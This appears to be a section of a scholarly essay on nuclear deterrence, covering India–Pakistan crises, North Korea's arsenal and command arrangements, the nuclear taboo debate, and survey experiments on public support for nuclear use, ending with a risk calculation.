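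S. Paul Kapur, in *Dangerous Deterrent* (2007), argued that the Kargil conflict might not have happened at all without nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan had been fairly peaceful for much of the period between 1971 and the late 1980s. Pakistan wanted to change the border but could not risk provoking its stronger neighbour. Nuclear weapons gave Pakistan some protection against a full Indian invasion, and they made other governments eager to step in whenever fighting began.

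Kapur's explanation is almost the reverse of the usual stability–instability paradox. He thought Pakistan benefited from the possibility that a small conflict would turn nuclear. If India and the United States were certain that it could not, India would have less reason to hold back and Washington less reason to mediate. Clary cites earlier research by Narang that supports part of this. In past crises, signs of activity around Pakistan's nuclear weapons helped draw the United States in, and in some cases Pakistan seems to have meant them mainly for Washington.

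Ganguly replied that Pakistan had tried to take Kashmir by force in 1947 and 1965, before it had the bomb. The rebellion that began in Indian-held Kashmir in 1989 also had local causes, including an election that many Kashmiris believed India's allies had rigged. Pakistan therefore did not need the bomb to provoke India, though the bomb may still have made provocation more attractive. The planners of Kargil seem to have expected nuclear weapons to deter India from widening the war.

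Narang and Sagan share much of Kapur's pessimism but give more weight to luck and to the way each crisis goes further than the last. India's responses have escalated from no military action in 2008 to a ground raid, then air strikes, then missiles against air bases. One of McClafferty's interviewees said that the next confrontation "will not start from zero".

### Which facts would settle the argument?

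If India held back in the earlier crises because its leaders feared nuclear war, then nuclear weapons helped keep the peace. But Menon's reasons for restraint after Mumbai were mostly political. In 1999 India also wanted foreign support, and its army chief, V. P. Malik, has said that he would have asked to cross the Line of Control if the army could not win otherwise. Optimists can answer that India wanted foreign support partly because of nuclear fear, since that fear was why other governments cared so much about Kargil.

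Nuclear fear alone does not easily explain India's later behaviour. Pakistan's arsenal grew from a handful of warheads in 1999 to about 170, yet India used more force against Pakistani territory each time it retaliated after 2008. Its leaders seem to have learned that limited strikes do not bring a nuclear response. This looks more like the learning to win that Bell and Miller described than the growing caution that Waltz hoped for. But there may be a limit India has not tried to cross. It has kept its army out of Pakistan, and occupying territory is the clearest of Kidwai's thresholds. An Indian ground invasion would badly damage the optimists' case even if neither side used nuclear weapons.

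The other open question is how well leaders controlled events. McClafferty uses a scheme by Mark Bell and Julia McDonald that sorts nuclear crises by how strong the reasons are to use nuclear weapons first and how well leaders can control escalation. She judges that in May 2025 those reasons were weak and control was fairly good, but that control is getting worse. Most of the escalation was deliberate, but leaders had little time, fake videos showed officials apologizing or conceding defeat, and both sides fired missiles close to sensitive targets. An accidental missile launch like India's in 2022 could easily have looked like a deliberate attack.

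Akram lists several ways a future war could turn nuclear, most of them mistakes. One side might unknowingly hit nuclear weapons, strike the other's leaders, mistake a conventional missile for a nuclear one, or lose control of a field commander. His article is openly partisan, but much the same dangers worried Sagan. The best evidence on them would be a reliable record of what Pakistan did with its warheads on 9 and 10 May. If the parts stayed in storage, the crisis was probably further from nuclear war than American officials feared, but if soldiers were assembling weapons while Indian missiles hit nearby bases, it was much closer than the low death toll suggests.

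As with the Cold War's false alarms, the peaceful outcomes are weak evidence of how dangerous each crisis was. Even if each crisis had carried a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war, the two countries would have had about a 53 per cent chance of avoiding one in all six.

The lessons the two governments drew may matter more for the next crisis. Many Indian officials believe India exposed Pakistan's nuclear threats as a bluff and forced it to ask for a ceasefire. Pakistani officials believe their country's retaliation made India stop. Each side therefore has reason to expect the other to back down first next time. Trachtenberg thought such expectations could lead two governments to war even if both believed in deterrence.

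## Can one ruler with a small arsenal deter and be deterred?

In India and Pakistan, generals, ministers and diplomats can argue with the leader during a crisis. North Korea is a personalist regime, a dictatorship in which one leader faces few institutional checks. Kim Jong Un has ruled it since his father died in 2011. His main enemy, the United States, has about sixty times as many usable warheads and has promised to defend South Korea and Japan.

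Waltz's reasoning implies that the United States and a ruler with a small arsenal should still deter each other. But an American first strike might destroy most of that arsenal, and a ruler whom nobody dares to contradict may not weigh his losses as Waltz assumed.

### Six tests and about sixty warheads

North Korea tested nuclear devices in 2006, 2009 and 2013, twice in 2016, and in September 2017. The first explosion was equivalent to less than a thousand tonnes of TNT and the last probably to more than a hundred thousand, several times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. North Korea announced an end to testing in 2018 and blew up the entrances to two test tunnels. According to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026), North Korea began restoring tunnels in 2022, and American intelligence agencies think it could now hold a seventh test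 at any time.

The Federation of American Scientists' *North Korean Nuclear Weapons, 2024* (2024) estimated that North Korea had assembled around 50 warheads, about ten fewer than SIPRI's newer count. Both estimates are rough because North Korea expelled the last international inspectors in 2009.

Most of the warheads probably use enriched uranium. SIPRI puts the plutonium stock at about 40 kg, which is enough for five bombs at the IAEA's figure of 8 kg each, or ten if North Korean designers need only half as much. It estimates that the known enrichment plant at Yongbyon can do 8,000 to 16,000 units of enrichment work a year. Producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, containing 25 kg of uranium-235, takes roughly 5,400 units, so this plant could supply one and a half to three bombs a year. North Korea has another plant at Kangson and is probably building a third.

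Few of North Korea's missiles can reach the American mainland. In 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the country had ten or fewer intercontinental missiles but might have 50 by 2035. It has many more short-range missiles that can hit South Korea. Kim has also promoted tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for use against military targets in a regional war. North Korea has displayed what it calls a tactical warhead, which it claims fits at least eight delivery systems, including an underwater drone.

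On 25 November 2026 Kim toured nuclear material factories and a weapons institute. He said North Korea should concentrate on deploying tactical nuclear weapons "across multiple domains", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *NKorea's Kim Urges Wider Tactical Nuclear Weapons Deployment on Facility Tour* (2026). Xinhua's *Top DPRK leader inspects nuclear materials production sites* (2026) reports that he blamed the growing nuclear alliance of "enemy states" around the peninsula. Days earlier he had ignored President Trump's offer to meet, according to PBS News' *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026). In *What Kim Jong Un's latest nuclear tour signals*, Panda (2026) called the tour Kim's most significant inspection of warheads since 2023 and thought Kim might also have been hinting at the kind of arms control talks he would accept.

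### How well does a small force have to work?

In a chapter of Narang and Sagan's book, Jeffrey Lewis and Ankit Panda examine how new nuclear states decide when they have enough weapons, and what happens if their enemies disagree.

Suppose North Korea has ten intercontinental missiles. Each has a 20 per cent chance of surviving an American first strike, and a survivor has a 50 per cent chance of working and reaching a city. Each missile then has a 10 per cent chance of success, and the probability that at least one succeeds is

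1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent.

If there is also a 30 per cent chance that all ten share a fatal flaw, such as a heat shield that fails on re-entry, the figure falls to about 46 per cent. That is still far above the 1 per cent that would deter an attacker in the earlier example. An unreliable force can therefore deter an attack that the United States does not urgently need to make.

But the two governments may make very different estimates. In November 2017, Kim tested a larger intercontinental missile, the Hwasong-15, and declared his nuclear force complete. The next month, the US defense secretary, James Mattis, said the missile was not yet a capable threat to the United States. North Korea had fired it almost straight up, so the test did not show whether a warhead could survive re-entry on a normal path.

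If Kim thinks he has enough weapons to deter Washington but Washington disagrees, he may take risks that he wrongly believes are safe. If Washington is already deterred but Kim doesn't believe it, he may build more weapons and prepare to fire them early. His shorter-range missiles can hit Seoul or Tokyo even if he has none that can reach America. This reduces the first danger, but only if an American president cares enough about those cities to be deterred.

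### When the law allows nuclear use

A 2013 law let Kim order nuclear strikes only to repel an invasion or attack by a hostile nuclear state and to retaliate. A new law in September 2022 went much further. It lists five situations in which North Korea may use nuclear weapons, which NK Pro's *Full text* compares with the earlier rules:

1. An attack with nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction has begun or seems imminent.
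2. An attack of any kind on the country's leaders or its nuclear command has begun or seems imminent.
3. A fatal attack on important strategic sites has begun or seems imminent.
4. North Korea needs to stop a war from spreading or dragging on, or to take the initiative in one.
5. Some other catastrophe threatens the state's existence or its people's safety.

The fourth condition could cover almost any war that North Korea was losing. The law also rules out using nuclear weapons against countries without them, unless they join a nuclear state in attacking North Korea. This offers little reassurance to South Korea, which would fight alongside the United States.

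Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, pointed out that the parliament that passed the law is largely symbolic and could hardly stop Kim Jong Un from ignoring it. The law is therefore better evidence of what he wants his enemies to believe than of what he would do. Ellen Kim, in *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, thought that stating the conditions made North Korea's intentions somewhat clearer, but that another part of the law could make a crisis less stable. Under that part, if an enemy attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately".

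### Who could launch if Kim were dead?

Kim faces an extreme form of the always/never dilemma, because anyone else who can launch is a possible rival. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), an analysis from a website that specializes in North Korea, describes five ways he could handle this:

| Model | How it works | Drawback for Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Units carry out an order he prepared in advance | The plan is inflexible, and enemies may doubt that it would work |
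| Devolution | A named successor takes over | The heir could become a rival, or choose survival over retaliation |
| Delegation | Kim orders a strike and officers settle the details | He may give the order too early or too late |
| Pre-delegation | Officers may launch if they lose contact with him | They may launch by mistake, and he looks replaceable |
| Hybrid | Only units with short-range weapons get advance authority | The same risks remain in those units |

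The analysis found North Korea's 2022 nuclear law closest to the automatic model. That model suits a ruler who replaces his top generals as often as Kim does, because it lets nobody else decide. The law also mentions a command body, appointed by Kim, that helps him from decision to launch, so it doesn't necessarily describe a system that launches without human involvement.

North Korea's revised constitution, which South Korea made public in May 2026, says that Kim "may" delegate the authority to use nuclear weapons to this command body. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says the provision probably just put existing wartime plans into writing. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) calls the provision new because North Korea had never mentioned delegation before. That paper suggests that mobile missiles hidden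 in remote areas might be useless if they lost contact with the capital.

North Korea's constitution allows Kim to delegate nuclear command, and nobody outside the country knows whether he has. The article on nuclear command does not require a nuclear strike if he is killed, contrary to what The News International reported in *North Korea 'will fire nuclear weapon' if Kim is killed* (2026).

### Threatening the ruler's life

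South Korea has threatened Kim personally. Its "three-axis" system, which APLN's *North Korea's Nuclear Use Doctrine* dates to 2016, combines pre-emptive strikes (the "Kill Chain") on missiles about to launch with missile defences and attacks on the North's leaders. South Korean and American forces have also practised killing the leadership in joint exercises. The threat makes sense if Kim cares most about his own life, because he should then avoid anything that would provoke such an attack.

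But the threat also gives him a reason to fire early. South Korea has to hit his missiles before they launch, so he could lose them if he waits. An exercise or the movement of a few launchers could persuade one side that the other was about to attack.

Suppose Kim thinks there is a probability *q* that his enemies are about to kill him. If he waits, his chance of surviving is 1 − *q*. If he fires first, he has a chance *s* of surviving their response. Firing first improves his chances only if

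*q* > 1 − *s*.

If a ruler has a 5 per cent chance of surviving an American nuclear response, he would need to be more than 95 per cent sure that an attack was coming before striking first. This supports the optimists, because a ruler who wants to live should almost never start a nuclear war. But if he thought a small nuclear strike might frighten his enemies into stopping, he might put his chance of survival at 40 per cent, and being 60 per cent sure would be enough. Tactical weapons could therefore make first use more tempting by giving him some hope of surviving it.

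Kim could order his officers in advance to retaliate if he is killed. Enemies have reason to believe that he would give this order, since he would lose nothing if his officers retaliated after his death. They have less reason to believe that the officers would obey it, because the officers might still hope to survive. If Kim shares this doubt, he has another reason to fire while he is still in command.

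### What each side held back from in 2017

North Korea tested its first two intercontinental missiles in July 2017. On 8 August President Trump threatened it with "fire and fury", and North Korea said it was considering firing four missiles into the sea near Guam, an American territory with important military bases. Kim set the Guam plan aside within days, saying he would watch what the Americans did. But North Korea fired missiles over Japan on 29 August and 15 September, and carried out its largest nuclear test between those launches.

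Trump then told the United Nations that the United States would "totally destroy" North Korea if forced to defend itself or its allies. American bombers flew up North Korea's east coast, and officials in Washington reportedly discussed a limited strike. After the Hwasong-15 test in November, Kim offered to send athletes to the Winter Olympics in South Korea. He met Trump in Singapore in June 2018, but their talks broke down in Hanoi the following February.

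Neither side attacked the other. American threats did not stop Kim from testing weapons, but he avoided firing towards Guam. He could reasonably judge that the United States would not start a war over a test but might over a stray missile that hit its territory, and a ruler who responds to deterrence would make that distinction. It is harder to say what restrained Washington, because American planners already feared in 1994 that North Korean artillery would devastate Seoul.

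Deterrence has worked less well against smaller attacks on South Korea. In 2010 an explosion sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan* and killed 46 sailors. An international investigation led by South Korea blamed a North Korean torpedo, but North Korea denied responsibility. Later that year North Korean artillery killed four people on Yeonpyeong Island. In November 2022 a North Korean missile landed south of the maritime boundary, and South Korean aircraft fired three missiles into the sea north of it. A month later, North Korean drones flew into the South, one of them as far as Seoul, and South Korea sent drones north in return. When President Yoon sent drones over Pyongyang in 2024, North Korea responded only with threats.

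The Institute for the Study of War expects a stronger arsenal to embolden North Korea. The record since 2010 gives this little support, because the arsenal has grown several times over and no later clash has killed as many people as the violence that year. North Korean agents also killed 115 people by bombing an airliner in 1987, long before the country had nuclear weapons. The violence of 2010 came four years after the first nuclear test, which fits the idea that nuclear states are most dangerous when their arsenals are new. But Kim Jong Il was then preparing his son to take over, and may have wanted to show the army that the family was still tough.

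### Did the bomb prevent an invasion?

North Korea's state media credit the country's "nuclear shield and sword" with sparing it an attack like the one on Iran, according to Gulf Times' *Why North Korea's nuclear arsenal is a growing worry*. The comparison is strong because both governments were hostile to the United States and had missiles that could hit its allies, but Iran had no bomb.

However, nobody invaded North Korea between the end of the Korean War in 1953 and its first nuclear test in 2006. Besides the artillery near Seoul, it has a defence treaty with China, and it signed another with Russia in 2024. Iran had no comparable protection. The bomb probably makes an invasion of North Korea even less likely, but it doesn't explain all seventy-three years without one.

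### Are personalist rulers harder to deter?

Narang and Sagan describe a "personalist paradox". Personalist rulers are more likely than others to seek the bomb, and to cheat on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because few people at home can stop them. But they are less likely to succeed, because they weaken the institutions that a long scientific project needs. Iraq and Libya failed, but North Korea succeeded, and Narang and Sagan fear that other dictators will copy its methods.

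Political scientist Rose McDermott argues in the same book that these rulers are harder to deter once they have the bomb. They choose relatives and loyal followers over experts, and nobody around them wants to deliver bad news. Saddam Hussein, for example, believed that his chemical and biological weapons had stopped the United States from overthrowing him in 1991. Such rulers also learn poorly from their mistakes because nobody will point them out, and no institution restrains their paranoia or desire for revenge.

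McDermott emphasizes shame, which depends on how other people judge someone. She cites experiments in the United States, India, Israel and fifteen small-scale societies, where the shame people expected to feel about an action closely matched how badly their own communities would think of them for it. She concludes that a humiliated ruler may escalate a conflict to get revenge. If so, insulting a dictator in public could be riskier than threatening him in private.

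These experiments are good evidence that shame works similarly across cultures, but much weaker evidence about nuclear war, because their participants were not rulers who risked death if they lashed out. When Trump mocked Kim as "Rocket Man" at the United Nations, Kim called him a "dotard" and did not attack. Stalin is another difficulty for McDermott, since he had the bomb for more than three years and never used it. She replies that the huge Soviet bureaucracy made his rule more stable, which is plausible but hard to test.

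One of McDermott's examples can also support the optimists. In recorded meetings, Saddam said people would have called him stupid if he had used chemical or biological weapons when his survival was not at stake. McDermott takes this as a sign that Saddam cared more about his reputation than about the destruction. But Saddam had used chemical weapons freely against Iranian soldiers and Kurdish villagers in the 1980s, and he held them back in 1991 against enemies with nuclear weapons. He seems to have understood that these enemies, unlike his earlier victims, could destroy him.

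An optimist can also point out that losing power is worse for a dictator than for an elected leader, who retires after a defeat. McDermott notes that an overthrown dictator may end up in prison or dead. Kim should therefore be very reluctant to start a war that would end his rule, even if he cares little about his people. McDermott also allows that some rulers may want the bomb mainly for international status, which could make them less inclined to threaten anyone with it.

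This argument is convincing while Kim feels secure, but if he thought he was about to fall anyway, he might gamble, like Hitler in Waltz's example. He might also misjudge the danger if his intelligence chiefs have learned to tell him what he already suspects.

### Accident, succession and collapse

Kim's wish to survive does not protect against a technical failure or a mistaken report. Outsiders know little about how North Korea stores its warheads or whether they have code locks. False alarms can also occur in the United States. In January 2018 an emergency worker in Hawaii mistakenly sent a warning of an incoming missile to people's phones, and officials took 38 minutes to correct it. American forces knew there was no missile, but North Korea's warning system is less capable, and a similar error there might be harder to catch.

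Kim's death from natural causes would be dangerous too. In April 2020 he disappeared from public view for about three weeks, and some foreign media reported that he was dead or gravely ill. If he died suddenly during a crisis, officers who lost contact with him would have to work out whether an enemy had killed him. A publicly named successor could reassure them, but 38 North's analysts thought naming one would weaken Kim's hold on power.

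If North Korea's government collapsed, South Korea, the United States and China would all want to secure the warheads before someone sold or fired them. Any of them might send in troops. A North Korean commander could mistake those troops for the invasion the weapons were supposed to prevent, and there might be no ruler left in Pyongyang to deter or negotiate with.

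## Is non-use explained by a moral taboo?

Since 1945, nuclear states have not used the bomb even against countries that, unlike North Korea, cannot threaten nuclear retaliation. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan without using it. The United States also accepted a stalemate in Korea in 1953, and China pulled out of Vietnam in 1979 after a costly invasion that lasted about a month. Some of the opponents in these wars had nuclear-armed backers, but none had a bomb of its own.

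The American political scientist Nina Tannenwald gave the best-known explanation in *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999). She argued that a growing belief that nuclear weapons were illegitimate made American leaders less likely to use them. She thought nobody could explain the overall pattern without this belief, though it did not explain every case. The belief might also help explain why Argentina dared to fight Britain, and why most countries without the bomb do not live in constant fear of those that have it.

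The taboo is a belief, so eighty-one years without nuclear use do not prove that anyone holds it. Tannenwald therefore examined what American officials said and wrote when they considered using the bomb. She looked for signs that they saw other people's revulsion as a reason not to use it, or that they thought using it was simply wrong. If they discussed only targets, stockpiles and the risk of a wider war, that would be evidence against her theory.

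### How the bomb came to seem different

Few American officials in 1945 thought it was wrong to use the atomic bomb. Allied bombers had already burned down large parts of many German and Japanese cities, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that the bomb had seemed "as legitimate" as any other explosive weapon.

In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald (2005) credited much of the change to anti-nuclear campaigners, the United Nations and governments without the bomb. Militaries had traditionally judged a weapon's morality by how it was used. The campaigners thought any use of a nuclear weapon was wrong, however small the weapon, and their view gradually prevailed. The United States resisted it for years because it wanted to be free to use nuclear weapons in self-defence. This counts against the theory that powerful states create international norms to suit themselves.

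International law has moved more slowly. In 1996 the World Court found that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but it could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them if its survival was at stake. A treaty banning the weapons came into force in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

### Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf

When China entered the Korean War in late 1950, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff had several military reasons not to use the bomb. They had few bombs and wanted to keep them for Europe, they saw few good targets in Korea, and they feared that an indecisive attack would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. But a State Department official warned that much of the world saw the bomb as a "peculiar monster". When President Truman gave the impression at a press conference that he might use it, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried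 to Washington.

Tannenwald suspects that moral unease influenced the military arguments too, because officers who favoured using the bomb tended to find good targets and those who opposed it did not. But some officers may have opposed it because they saw no good targets.

The records of Eisenhower's first months as president are better evidence, because he was willing to use the bomb and complained about the obstacles. The American stockpile had grown from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187 in 1953, so scarcity was no longer a good reason for restraint. In March 1953 he agreed with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the "tabu" on atomic weapons "would have to be destroyed". He said this privately to his advisers, so he probably wasn't bluffing. In May the National Security Council approved a plan for a major attack on China, including atomic weapons, in case the peace talks failed.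 China agreed to acceptable terms a few weeks later. Fear of world opinion may have delayed an atomic attack, but nobody knows whether it would have prevented one.

During the Vietnam War, some leaders had moral objections of their own. Robert McNamara said that he had privately advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first, although official policy was to threaten first use in Europe. In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, told State Department planners about hypothetical weapons that would use a nuclear explosion to propel metal projectiles, so that the target suffered only conventional damage. The planners opposed the idea even when he changed the hypothetical so that the nuclear explosion took place in the United States. Their objection can't have been to the damage in Vietnam. Their reaction is probably Tannenwald's best evidence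 that officials had come to reject nuclear weapons as such. But Johnson's advisers also worried that using them might bring China into the war.

Richard Nixon seems to have had no moral objection to using nuclear weapons. Tannenwald thinks he would probably have used small ones in Vietnam if he could have kept it secret. In 1969 his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, helped to plan an offensive called Duck Hook, which may have included nuclear strikes on North Vietnamese supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after huge protests that October, but the protesters opposed the whole war and most of Duck Hook was conventional, so its cancellation is weak evidence about nuclear weapons in particular.

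Before the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush decided not to retaliate with nuclear or chemical weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones. He kept this from Saddam Hussein, and American officials hinted at a nuclear response. Bush's chief of staff, John Sununu, reportedly dismissed the idea of using small nuclear weapons, saying "we just don't do things like that". But the United States was far stronger than Iraq and didn't need nuclear weapons. Tannenwald replies that it had developed such good conventional weapons partly because nuclear ones had become so hard to use. She also thinks the taboo had the unfortunate side effect of drawing attention away from other kinds of destruction, such as the bombing of Iraq's power and water systems, which led to many civilian deaths from disease and shortages.

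### A taboo or a tradition?

T. V. Paul, a political scientist at McGill University, thought "taboo" was too strong a word, since nuclear states still plan for nuclear use and threaten it. In his 2009 book *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, he argued that leaders hold back mainly because they care about their country's reputation and fear setting a precedent. A government that used the bomb would look reckless and lose friends, and other states might later use the bomb or decide they needed one. The longer the tradition lasts, the more a government has to lose by being the first to break it.

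The two theories differ on what a leader would do if he could use a nuclear weapon secretly. A leader who shares the taboo would still refuse, but one who cares only about reputation might go ahead. Nixon and Eisenhower fit Paul's account better, while McNamara and Cohen's audience fit Tannenwald's. The early records are a problem for part of Paul's account, because Tannenwald found that American leaders in the early 1950s worried a great deal about world opinion but very little about the precedent they would set.

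A tradition may also be easier to destroy than a taboo. Once a state has used a nuclear weapon, the next government to consider using one no longer has an unbroken record to protect, but people who think nuclear use is wrong would have no reason to change their minds. Narang and Sagan worry that some rulers care too little about the distant future for a tradition to restrain them.

### What people say they would accept

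If most people had absorbed a strict taboo, they would reject a nuclear attack whatever its military advantages. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) tested this in *Atomic Aversion* by giving Americans fictional news stories about an al-Qaeda weapons laboratory in Syria and asking them to choose between nuclear and conventional strikes on it. Only about a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, but about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed.

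Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, wanted to recreate Truman's dilemma of 1945. In July 2015, according to Stanford University (2017), they gave a representative sample of Americans a story in which Iran attacked an American warship and Congress declared war. The president could send troops to Tehran, at a cost of about 20,000 American lives, or bomb an Iranian city to make Iran surrender. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports that 55.6 per cent preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 47.7 per cent one that would kill two million.

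In another version of the story, 67 per cent preferred a conventional bombing that would also kill 100,000 civilians. The difference of about 11 percentage points is a rough measure of people's aversion to nuclear weapons themselves, apart from the number of deaths, and suggests that this aversion is real but modest. Older polls had suggested a much stronger aversion, because American approval of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki fell from 85 per cent in 1945 to 45 per cent in 2015.

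Americans are not unusual in this respect. *Kettles of Hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) reports a similar experiment in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. Israelis were the most willing to support nuclear use and the British the least, while Americans and the French were roughly equal. In all four countries, about half or more supported using nuclear weapons when they worked better than conventional ones, but support fell as civilian deaths rose.

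*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that varied how many American soldiers the bomb would save. In late 2024, 2,957 Americans were given versions of the Iran story in which the United States would win the ground war anyway, but a nuclear strike would end it sooner and prevent further American deaths. The table shows the percentage who preferred the strike.

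| Expected American deaths in the ground war | Strike killing 100,000 civilians | Strike killing 2 million civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 13.8 | 14.8 |
| 100 | more than 20 | more than 20 |
| 40,000 | 50.0 | 35.9 |

With 100 soldiers at risk, more than a fifth of participants chose the smaller strike, even though it would kill 1,000 Iranian civilians for every American it saved. With 40,000 at risk, it would kill 2.5 civilians for every American saved, and half still refused. Most people therefore seem to object to nuclear use at first, but many will drop that objection if enough of their own soldiers are in danger. Support was lower than Sagan and Valentino had found, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the 2024 participants were paid volunteers from an online survey site.

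Slovic and colleagues asked about eight views that they associated with punitiveness, such as support for the death penalty. People who held at least five of them were almost five times as likely to favour a nuclear strike as those who held one or none. Overall support for nuclear use also rose when people who had first seen only the strike that would kill two million were allowed to choose the smaller one as well. A president's advisers could have the same effect by presenting a terrible option beside a worse one.

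Paul's theory assumes that a country that used the bomb would lose support abroad. Schwartz (2024) tested this in the United States and India with scenarios that varied which country carried out the attack. Writing in Lawfare, he reported that people were no less supportive when an allied or partner country used nuclear weapons than when their own did. Between 37 and 54 per cent approved when a foreign country used them. However, none of the targets had nuclear weapons, so people had less reason to fear a wider nuclear war. His results challenge both Paul and Tannenwald, because they suggest that a country might lose less support among friendly foreigners after a nuclear attack than its leaders expect.

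### Do leaders think like the public?

An obvious objection to the survey evidence is that members of the public do not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They answer in a few minutes and face no consequences. The survey's scenarios also give them more certainty than a real president would have, since they can assume that the bomb will save American soldiers and that nobody will retaliate with a nuclear weapon. In a 2018 study of twenty-six American war games, Reid Pauly found that the officials and other experts who played them were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against enemies without the bomb.

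Leaders have sometimes been less reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. According to Tannenwald, by 1954 most Americans opposed using them first, while Eisenhower and Dulles were still trying to make them seem ordinary. Horschig argues in *Israel and the Nuclear Norm* that public support could embolden a leader who already wants to use the bomb, and that leaders can create such support by exaggerating threats. In her experiment in Israel, people were more willing to support a nuclear strike after she reminded them of their own mortality.

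The surveys weaken one of Tannenwald's explanations for restraint, which is that leaders fear a public outcry. Nixon feared one, but a future president whose army was losing thousands of soldiers might have much less reason to. The surveys do not show that leaders lack moral objections.

### Russia's threats over Ukraine

Russia's war in Ukraine is the nearest thing to a recent test, because in late 2022 a nuclear state was losing ground to a country that had neither nuclear weapons nor an ally bound to defend it. Vladimir Putin had made nuclear threats since the invasion began that February, when he warned other countries that interfering would bring consequences they had never seen. Three days later he ordered his nuclear forces onto higher alert. In September, after his army had fled from much of the Kharkiv region, he promised to defend Russian territory by all available means and said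 he was not bluffing. He then claimed to annex four Ukrainian regions, including land that Ukraine still held.

The American estimate of a 50 per cent chance of Russian nuclear use applied only if the Russian rout continued or, according to Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea, the peninsula that Russia had seized in 2014. If there was a 20 per cent chance of Ukraine threatening Crimea that autumn, for example, this would have made the overall risk

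0.2 × 0.5 = 10 per cent,

plus any risk of nuclear use in other circumstances. Russia's troops then withdrew from Kherson in fairly good order, and the Ukrainian army did not reach Crimea. The condition was never met, so Putin's restraint does not show that the estimate was wrong or that a taboo stopped him.

Ukraine could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, but the United States had threatened severe consequences. In Ankara that November, CIA director William Burns repeated the warning to the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service. Putin could not be sure what the Americans would do, and by Waltz's reasoning even a small chance of war with the United States should have deterred him. But American officials had reason to take Putin's threats seriously even after making their own.

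Russia's friends also objected. That November China's leader, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons in Europe, and the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia, China and India, declared their use or threat "inadmissible". China and India were buying much of Russia's oil, so their disapproval could have been expensive for Russia. Tannenwald would expect the norm to restrain a leader who did not share it through this kind of pressure. But China also had a selfish reason to object, because a Russian nuclear attack might have persuaded Japan and South Korea to build nuclear weapons.

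Nuclear weapons might not have helped Russia much in Ukraine. Ukrainian troops were scattered along a long front, so Russia might have needed many weapons to stop them, and fallout could have reached its own soldiers and land it claimed. The American Joint Chiefs had similar doubts about using nuclear weapons in Korea.

American warnings probably mattered, since they gave Putin a reason to hold back that did not depend on his conscience or on pressure from friendly governments. It is much harder to tell whether Chinese and Indian objections added anything, and there is no good evidence that Putin had a moral objection. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops seized part of Russia's Kursk region, and Russia drove most of them out over the following months without using nuclear weapons. This suggests that losing some territory was not enough to make Putin use them, but it does not show what he would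 do if he thought his government was about to fall.

### Would the taboo restrain newer nuclear states?

Tannenwald's evidence is almost entirely American, and she thought the United States might be a fairly easy case for her theory because its leaders answer to voters and a free press. She suggested that Israel and Pakistan might respect the norm only to avoid offending countries that believed in it. According to Narang and Sagan, she later worried that the taboo was vanishing.

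A policy of first use does not prove that a government lacks moral restraint. The United States threatened to use nuclear weapons first in Europe throughout the Cold War, while McNamara privately opposed ever using them first. Pakistani generals may have similar doubts, but admitting them would weaken their threats.

A bigger problem is that even the Americans most strongly opposed to using nuclear weapons made exceptions. General Matthew Ridgway, who commanded American forces in Korea, called using them "the ultimate in immorality" except in retaliation or to save the homeland. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state under Kennedy and Johnson, might have accepted a first strike to stop a massive Soviet invasion of western Europe. Pakistan and North Korea threaten to use nuclear weapons first mainly because they fear invasion by a stronger army. Their leaders could fully agree with Ridgway and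 still carry out that threat.

The surveys also suggest that a small battlefield weapon would cause less outrage than an attack on a city. If Pakistan fired one at Indian tanks in its own desert, it might kill very few civilians. People who object to nuclear weapons because they kill many innocent people would have less reason to condemn this. Only those who object to any nuclear explosion, like Cohen's audience, would see it as just as wrong as attacking a city.

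Foreign opinion may still matter. Pakistan relies on foreign loans and has repeatedly needed other governments to help end its crises with India. North Korea has less to lose, because it is already isolated and its people cannot vote Kim out, but it depends on China for most of its trade. Both countries would probably risk losing that support only if they were desperate, and a government facing conquest might no longer care much about foreign goodwill.

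The norm might survive one violation. Iraq used chemical weapons in the 1980s and Syria used them in its civil war, yet most governments still treat them as illegitimate. The outcome would depend largely on what happened to the state that broke the norm. If a nuclear weapon stopped an invasion and other countries soon resumed normal relations with the government that fired it, other weak states would have a strong reason to copy its policy.

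## How does the danger change with the number of nuclear states?

Nobody knows how likely nuclear war is in any given year. Eighty-one years without a nuclear war set an upper limit on the risk, but the limit is high, and for most of those years there were fewer nuclear states than there are now.

### What the long peace can prove

Suppose the chance of nuclear use has been the same in every year since 1945, and call it *p*. The chance of getting through 81 years without any is (1 − *p*)⁸¹. By a common convention in statistics, a value of *p* is too high to believe if it would have made such a long run less than 5 per cent likely. The upper limit is therefore the value at which

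(1 − *p*)⁸¹ = 0.05, or *p* ≈ 3.6 per cent a year.

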